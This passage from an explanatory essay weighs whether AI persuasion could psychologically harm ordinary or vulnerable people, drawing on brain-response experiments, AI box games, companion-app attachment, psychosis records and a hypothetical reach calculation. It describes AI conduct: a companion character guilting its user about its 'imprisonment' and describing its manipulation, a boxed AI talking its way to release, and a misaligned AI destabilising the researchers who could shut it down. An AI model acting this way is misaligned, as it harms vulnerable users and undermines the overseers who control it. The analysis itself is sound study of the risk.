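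More activity in the language areas is not the same as distress. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review that discusses the experiment, notes that "the language network is not the whole mind". It is also much easier to predict how hard someone will find a sentence than to predict what it will lead them to believe, fear or do.

The predictions were rough even for brain activity. For ordinary sentences, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.30, so the predictions accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Much of the rest was probably measurement noise. Tuckute and colleagues also tried something closer to an adversarial attack by altering random sentences to push the predicted response up or down. In two people, the sentences altered to raise the response increased the measured response by 57%, but those altered to lower it failed to do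 so. Many of the altered sentences read like lists of words.

There is therefore no evidence that a few words could cause a breakdown in just any person, and there is good reason to doubt it. In someone already in crisis, though, a few words can be the last of many causes of a breakdown.

### Whether a long conversation could harm many ordinary people

Over a long conversation, an AI can learn what the listener cares about, see how she reacts and adjust what it says.

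Some sceptics reply that intelligence is not what limits persuasion, because even a very clever AI can affect a listener only through text or sound, and learns about her only from what she chooses to tell it. They compare it to a superhuman chess program, which would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. They also describe levels of persuasive ability, including superpersuasion, that range from an ordinary salesman, through the most charismatic leaders in history, to a hypnotic power over people and finally complete control of their behaviour.

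The chess comparison gives the sceptics only limited support. Chess programs now often beat strong amateurs in fast games despite starting without a queen, so a big enough gap in skill can overcome a large handicap. But a queen is less than a quarter of a side's strength by the usual point count, and nobody knows how large a handicap it is for an AI to be limited to text.

The sceptics' historical examples are more convincing. Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife, largely because they believed he could help their sick son. Other people who met him were unmoved, and some of them murdered him. If the most famous persuaders owed much of their power to their listeners' circumstances, many people would also be hard for an equally talented AI to influence. Sceptics can accept that an AI might influence a great many people at once as strongly as a charismatic leader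 could, while doubting that it could influence any one of them much more strongly.

Others expect far greater harm. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, listed "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane" among possible AI disasters. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes this along with another of his predictions, that AI systems could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Anyone who joined a discussion would then risk somebody hijacking their values.

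In this debate, "insane" rarely means psychotic. Wei Dai's hijacked citizens would hold values somebody else had chosen, but they might eat, sleep and work as usual. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has warned that humanity could "die through insanity". *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023) explains that he meant technology might make people unable to understand one another. Either outcome could be a disaster for a society without causing psychological harm to most of its members.

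Kokotajlo did not expect even that. He thought persuasion tools would improve gradually and that defences would improve too, leaving public reasoning worse but not ruined. He also quotes a suggestion that many people may already protect themselves by ignoring clever arguments and judging whether the speaker seems friendly. That would make them harder to persuade by argument, but it might leave them more open to an AI that was good at seeming friendly.

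The experiments on political opinions are a reason to be cautious about predicting such harm, since even the AI that beat champion debaters had an effect that mostly faded within months. Those conversations were short. In Yudkowsky's longer "AI box" games, he played an AI confined to a computer and had at least two hours to persuade another player to release it. He won three of five games against people who had been confident they would refuse. But he has not published the conversations, the players knew no real AI would escape, and giving in did not make anyone ill.

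By PAHO's figures, only 5.6% of people who experience a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD. A conversation that seriously harmed one ordinary listener in ten would therefore be nearly twice as dangerous, by this measure, as the events that psychiatrists regard as traumatic. An AI might cause a woman intense distress for an hour by convincing her that something terrible had happened to her family, but a phone call would usually end the deception, and most people recover from worse. Nobody has tested whether a far more capable AI could do lasting damage in one conversation, but nothing known about persuasion or trauma suggests that it could do so to many ordinary people.

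### Whether sustained contact could harm vulnerable people

Weeks or months of contact remove some of these limits. The fading of an effect matters less if the person comes back before it has gone. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that an AI would only need to persuade people to trust it above other sources and to return before that trust wore off, rather than persuade them permanently in one go.

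The essay imagines a companion designed for one particular person, who can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there would be an even chance that the person had formed an emotional bond with it, and it would then influence their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic partner would. The author gave a 30% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but only 15% to a stronger ability, an even chance of making someone trust the AI above other sources even after a warning that it might be lying. The author calls these numbers "very made-up", but even someone worried about AI persuasion thought slow attachment twice as likely as rapid conversion.

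Some people have already formed such attachments. In an account published in early 2023, a man who understood how language models work describes creating a companion on a character app for fun. He was depressed and had just left a relationship. Soon he was talking to the character for hours and preferred its company to that of almost everyone he knew. When it asked whether keeping it imprisoned was ethical, he felt guilty and began planning to build it a better memory. The attachment ended only when he restarted the conversation and the character began describing how it manipulated people.

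This is one man's story, and he reported no lasting illness. But he had expected his technical knowledge to protect him, and it did not. Several readers described similar experiences, including one who had laughed at chatbots since the 1990s and was now trying to give them up. A sceptical reader asked the same character how to revive a dead cow and was told to consult a necromancer. The two may have reacted differently partly because they were looking for different things. The sceptical reader was trying to catch the character out, while the man who admired it had been generating several replies at a time and keeping the best.

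The evidence for actual harm is strongest among people who are already unwell. In Vanderbilt's hospital records, for example, chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis of 28 psychiatric patients. If an AI can make a vulnerable person worse by accident, as seems to have happened here, it could presumably do so on purpose, and it might also discourage that person from seeing the friends or doctors who could help. The main doubt is how much the chatbots contributed. But controlling partners and abusive parents do similar harm with words, so it would be surprising if an AI that somebody trusted and talked to every day could never do the same.

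### A hypothetical calculation of reach and targeting

How much harm an AI could do to a population depends on more than its power over any one person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in every 100 is vulnerable. A weak system seriously harms one in 1,000 of the vulnerable people who use it each month, and one in 100,000 of everyone else. If *n* people with the same monthly risk *r* use it for *m* months, and the risk stays constant, the expected number harmed is

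*n* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*).

A powerful system, by contrast, reaches only 100 people but seriously harms one in five of them within a month, whether or not they are vulnerable. The table applies the formula separately to vulnerable people and everyone else, then adds the results.

| System | People reached | Share who are vulnerable | Months | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 100 | 1% | 1 | 20 |
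| Weak | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 | about 20 |
| Weak | 1,000,000 | 1% | 12 | about 240 |
| Weak | 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 | about 505 |
| Weak | 1,000,000 | 50% | 12 | about 6,000 |

Even for a vulnerable person, a month with the weak system is 200 times less dangerous than a month with the powerful one. The weak system's reach makes up for this, because choosing a group in which half the people are vulnerable multiplies the harm by about 25, and keeping everyone for a year instead of a month multiplies it by about 12.

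These rates are invented, and real ones would not stay constant. Many people would leave in the first week, and those who stayed might be either the most dependent or the least affected. It might also be impossible to assemble a group in which half the people are vulnerable. But vulnerable people could be exposed more than others without anyone targeting them, because lonely or frightened people may choose to spend more time with a chatbot.

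Harm on the largest scale would be easier to notice. If the weak system's victims all developed psychosis, 240 extra cases scattered across a country might go unnoticed alongside the 150 to 1,000 cases that a million people would ordinarily have in a year. But 6,000 would be hard to miss, even in a group whose ordinary rate was several times higher.

### Intent, refusals and misuse

An AI can hurt people without intending to. Agreement, role-play and consistency with its own earlier messages can explain the delusional conversations so far without any hostile plan. A company could also accidentally create a more harmful system by training an AI companion to maximise the time people spend talking to it, because the training would reward whatever kept them talking. For some people, that might be a belief that nobody else understands them.

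Some writers fear that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not want, would try to mentally destabilize the researchers who could shut it down. This would be its best plan only if it could plot against particular people but had no easier way to get what it wanted. That might be true for a period, but the period could be short. *Risks from AI persuasion* treats manipulation as just one tool for an AI that is good at long-term strategy. It rates the separate danger from persuasion as perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from more familiar kinds of misalignment.

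Hostile instructions have not yet made a large difference in experiments. In the Google DeepMind study, a model told to manipulate people changed their minds about as often as the same model without those instructions. But those conversations were short and about public policy. An AI with a harmful aim might have more effect over months of contact, because it could choose when to act as well as what to write.

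Leading developers train their models to refuse requests to hurt people, and models sometimes resist harmful instructions, as GPT-5.2 did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories. But a model can refuse a harmful request only if it detects the harm. This is easy when someone asks for help driving a named person to despair, but harder when the request is to encourage a man to trust his instincts about his neighbours, which may be good or terrible advice depending on facts the model doesn't have. People can also remove the safeguards from some models that they download and run themselves.

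For now, any intent to harm is more likely to come from people than from an AI. A stalker or an abusive former partner already knows whom he wants to hurt and what that person fears, and an AI could save him time and effort. Governments have the money to work on a larger scale. *Risks from AI persuasion* cites an estimate that Chinese party workers have written about 500 million social media posts to improve the party's image. Those posts are meant to change opinions rather than make readers ill, but a government could use the same resources to intimidate exiles or journalists.

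Misuse of this kind usually leaves a written record. A company that runs the model can search its logs and close the abuser's account, and the victim can show the messages to a friend or the police. If the abuser runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the company has no logs, and stopping him depends much more on the victim and the people around her.
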